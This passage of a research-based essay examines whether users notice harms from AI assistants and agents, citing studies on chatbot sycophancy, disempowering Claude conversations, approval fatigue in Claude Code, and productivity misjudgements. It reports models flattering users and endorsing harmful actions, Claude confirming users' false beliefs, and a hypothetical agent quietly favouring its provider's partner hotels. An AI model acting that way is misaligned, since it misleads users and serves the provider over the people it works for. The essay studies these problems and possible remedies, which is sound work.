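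That discretion creates a new way for the provider to put its interests ahead of the user's. An agent might decline to press a hotel for compensation, supposedly out of fairness, when the hotel is one of its provider's partners. Providers should therefore publish the limits on their agents' loyalty, and lawmakers rather than providers should set the main protections for people other than the user.

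Some conflicts can be resolved without limiting an agent's loyalty. If each restaurant charged a £10 deposit that it kept when a customer cancelled, holding four spare tables would cost the traveller £40, so a loyal agent would usually book only one table.

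## Can users notice these harms and correct them?

Users often can't notice or correct these harms. They rate flattering answers highly, approve nearly everything a coding agent asks to do, and overestimate how much time AI saves them. They notice more when a mistake has visible consequences, or when a tool shows them what they have delegated.

All three worries depend on whether users can notice the harm and correct it. Users who see that they are losing a skill can practise it, and those who see that their agent leaves out half the news or favours certain hotels can change its settings or switch providers. Users who see nothing wrong have no reason to switch, so competition between providers won't protect them. A lost skill is easier to notice than a missing article or a better hotel, because users can test a skill by trying the task alone but would have to repeat the agent's search to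 find what it left out.

### Flattery that people rate highly

The best evidence that people like sycophantic AI comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

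The models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford Report (2026), that figure covers the general requests and the Reddit posts. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, since the gap was 48 points on the general requests, where people endorsed 39% of users, and 51 points on the Reddit posts, where people endorsed none. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

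These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model was 885 of the 3,027 general requests. The models are also old by now, as they were tested between March and August 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. But the models had no stored notes about the user in these tests, and such notes can make some models even more agreeable.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares those who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

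| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Of the people who got flattering replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the two experiments that compared chatbots directly, people were also 13% more willing to use the flattering chatbot again.

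In the live chats, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and immoral, whatever the user had done. Guilt after criticism may therefore explain some of the difference, and dislike of being attacked may explain some of the preference. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants often read neutral replies as support. They are good evidence that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but they don't show how much worse flattery is than balanced advice.

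Participants seemed not to notice the flattery, as they described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Those who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling advice as AI-generated would probably not protect them. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that flattery affects even users who recognise it, and that they do not realise it makes them more self-centred, according to Fortune (2026).

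Developers use ratings to train models and choose between versions, and they gain when users return, so they have two reasons to supply what these people preferred. The ratings come from users and leave out the friend who never gets an apology. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model's release. But after a single exchange, they measured only whether people said they would return. Someone who lost a friend after following a chatbot's advice might think less of it a year later.

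### What users regret

Real conversations give some idea of when users notice these harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against her own values. Other Claude models rated the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

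Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude usually confirmed what the user already believed, for example that relatives and government agencies were working together to stalk them. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

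The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential positively more often than average. Ratings were also above average when the user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted against their own values. In a typical case of the latter, someone sent a romantic partner a message Claude had written, regretted it, and told Claude it hadn't sounded like them.

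People therefore seem to notice a bad action more easily than a false belief. The method partly explains this, because the researchers often identified bad actions by users' expressions of regret. They would also have missed anyone who regretted a message but never told the chatbot. Still, someone who believes something false has no obvious reason to complain, and a user whose agent gave her a one-sided briefing wouldn't have one either.

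Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training rewards such replies. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as the average reply. This model had been trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. It didn't strongly favour flattery, as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't favour less disempowering replies either.

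### Approving an agent's actions

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action in advance or by watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

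Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest, because experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing information (32%). But users who approve every step have less need to interrupt because they can reject a bad one, so experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't establish that they catch more mistakes overall.

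Later figures suggest that approving each step was a weak safeguard anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. These users weren't necessarily careless, since nearly all the requests may have been harmless. To test this, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

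This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Mitchell and colleagues had described mainly from older research. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if a mistake could have destroyed their files. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Users paid much more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposed. They may have rejected some good plans just because they preferred another approach. Still, people may supervise better when they get a few decisions they understand than when they get hundreds of technical ones. The traveller from Leeds would probably check a shortlist of three hotels more carefully than 40 requests to open web pages.

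Anthropic used its results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The company was promoting its own product, but even a much less effective check would have blocked more of them than the testers did. However, the check is designed to catch destructive or risky actions, so it wouldn't stop an agent from booking a hotel worth £6 less to the traveller, and she now has fewer occasions to review what the agent is doing.

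### Judging one's own work with AI

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The sixteen developers, mentioned earlier, worked on their own software projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it (with a confidence interval from 102 to 139), but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that people need a lot of practice before AI tools make them much faster.

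The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI. The update doesn't compare developers' beliefs with the actual results, so it doesn't show whether they still overestimate the benefit.

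In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI increased the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people can use AI to finish many extra tasks that aren't worth much, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data when a simple chart would do. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the earlier trial, which would suggest that learning about this bias helps people correct it. They may also do different work or have overcorrected.

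Similar errors appear in much simpler tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. One group predicted they would use a chatbot for 33% of the tasks, but a separate group given the option used one for 47%. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant, and on the easiest tasks the chatbot slowed them down by 10 seconds.

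People predicted quite accurately how long they would take on their own, but they overlooked the time they would spend writing a request and reading the reply. An agent that works in the background may save some of that time, so these figures don't apply directly to delegation. But the traveller could make the same kind of error by counting the hour she saved on booking and forgetting the 40 minutes she later spent changing a ticket.

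Misjudging one's own ability matters more for deskilling than misjudging time. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their own performance by about 4. Wu and colleagues used people's results on logic puzzles in the phase with help to forecast their results without it, and the forecasts were too high for those who had used the AI. An employer or user who judges skill by assisted work is likely to overestimate it too.

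Experience may not correct these misjudgements. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), frequent users of AI understood their own choices about when to get help with an email no better than occasional users did, although people who felt comfortable with AI understood theirs better. The people least comfortable with AI thought that urgency mattered most in these choices and effort least, but what they chose suggested nearly the opposite.

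### How the harms could feed one another

Suppose the traveller delegates all her trips for two years. She no longer knows what a decent hotel in Lisbon costs, so an extra £40 looks normal. Her agent shows her only one hotel, so she has nothing to compare it with. The provider earns a commission on that hotel, and the agent tells her in a friendly report that she has made an excellent choice. She gives it five stars, delegates more, and knows even less about hotels by the next trip.

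Researchers have tested some of the links in this story, mostly with chatbots and over short periods.

| Link | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI leads to more use | People whom Yu and colleagues made use a chatbot for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% of those who had worked alone | Random assignment, but within one session |
| Handing over work weakens the ability to check it | Developers with an AI assistant did worse at finding errors in Shen and Tamkin's trial | Random assignment, but they were learning something new |
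| Flattery brings people back | Cheng and colleagues' participants were 13% more willing to return | Random assignment, but only stated intentions |
| High ratings make models more flattering | Sharma and colleagues found no strong push in either direction | One preference model and artificial prompts |
| Weaker skill makes someone a worse judge of an agent | In the experiment Appiah describes, people improved a program's results only on the task they were good at | A comparison of tasks, not of people who had lost a skill |
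| A narrower view hides a provider's bias | A user can't compare a choice with options she never saw | An inference from how agents work |

Yu and colleagues also found that people who had just used the chatbot were less likely to realise that working alone would have been faster, so using it strengthened both the habit and the mistaken belief behind it. They acknowledge that people may simply have kept doing what they had just been doing, and that this effect could disappear by the next day.

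Even if every link is real, the harms need not grow without limit. Suppose someone delegates 10% more of her work and loses enough skill that she delegates another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The total increase approaches 20%. If each step instead led to one at least as large, the total would keep growing. The experiments have not followed the same people long enough to show which pattern is closer to the truth.

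Reducing one of these harms can also reduce the others. A user who catches her agent in an expensive mistake may start checking its work, which gives her practice and shows her more options. She is more likely to catch one if she still knows something about the subject, so the early months of delegation may matter most.

### Signs that people can correct course

Many users worry about becoming too dependent on AI, according to Rainie and Anderson's poll. Some also limit how they use it without being told to. In the larger fractions trial by Liu and colleagues, 27% of participants given AI said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification rather than answers.

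People who notice a dependence don't always want to reduce it. One developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. These people may be right that the tools are worth a loss of skill, but they may also be overestimating how much the tools help them.

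The most promising remedy shows people what they have delegated. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. Most had a chatbot that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some of them saw a short message about how they had used the chatbot, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in the next problem. The message didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for, though the points weren't worth money.

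| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would request a full answer to a given problem, and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. The researchers found no evidence that the points helped. The share of people who requested at least one full answer was nearly the same with AI only (39%) and with feedback added (38%), so the feedback mainly made people request full answers less often. This approach leaves the choice to the user, unlike a tutor that withholds answers.

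The test came straight after the practice. The messages appeared after every problem, and people might start to ignore them after a few weeks, as they do with permission requests. The participants also knew that a test without AI was coming, whereas someone who delegates her correspondence usually faces no such test.

Testing people can correct their impressions of how much they understand. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), students using an ordinary AI tutor thought they understood more than they did, and a version that made them recall the material removed this illusion. Making people work alone for a while, however, may not lead them to use AI less. Yu and colleagues found that people who had just done two tasks alone used the chatbot no less afterwards than people who had done no tasks.

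An agent could offer similar feedback, for instance by telling its user that she hasn't written a reply to a client herself for six weeks. A record of the tasks she delegates would help her notice a skill she is no longer practising, but it wouldn't show her the articles the agent left out or the commission its provider earned.
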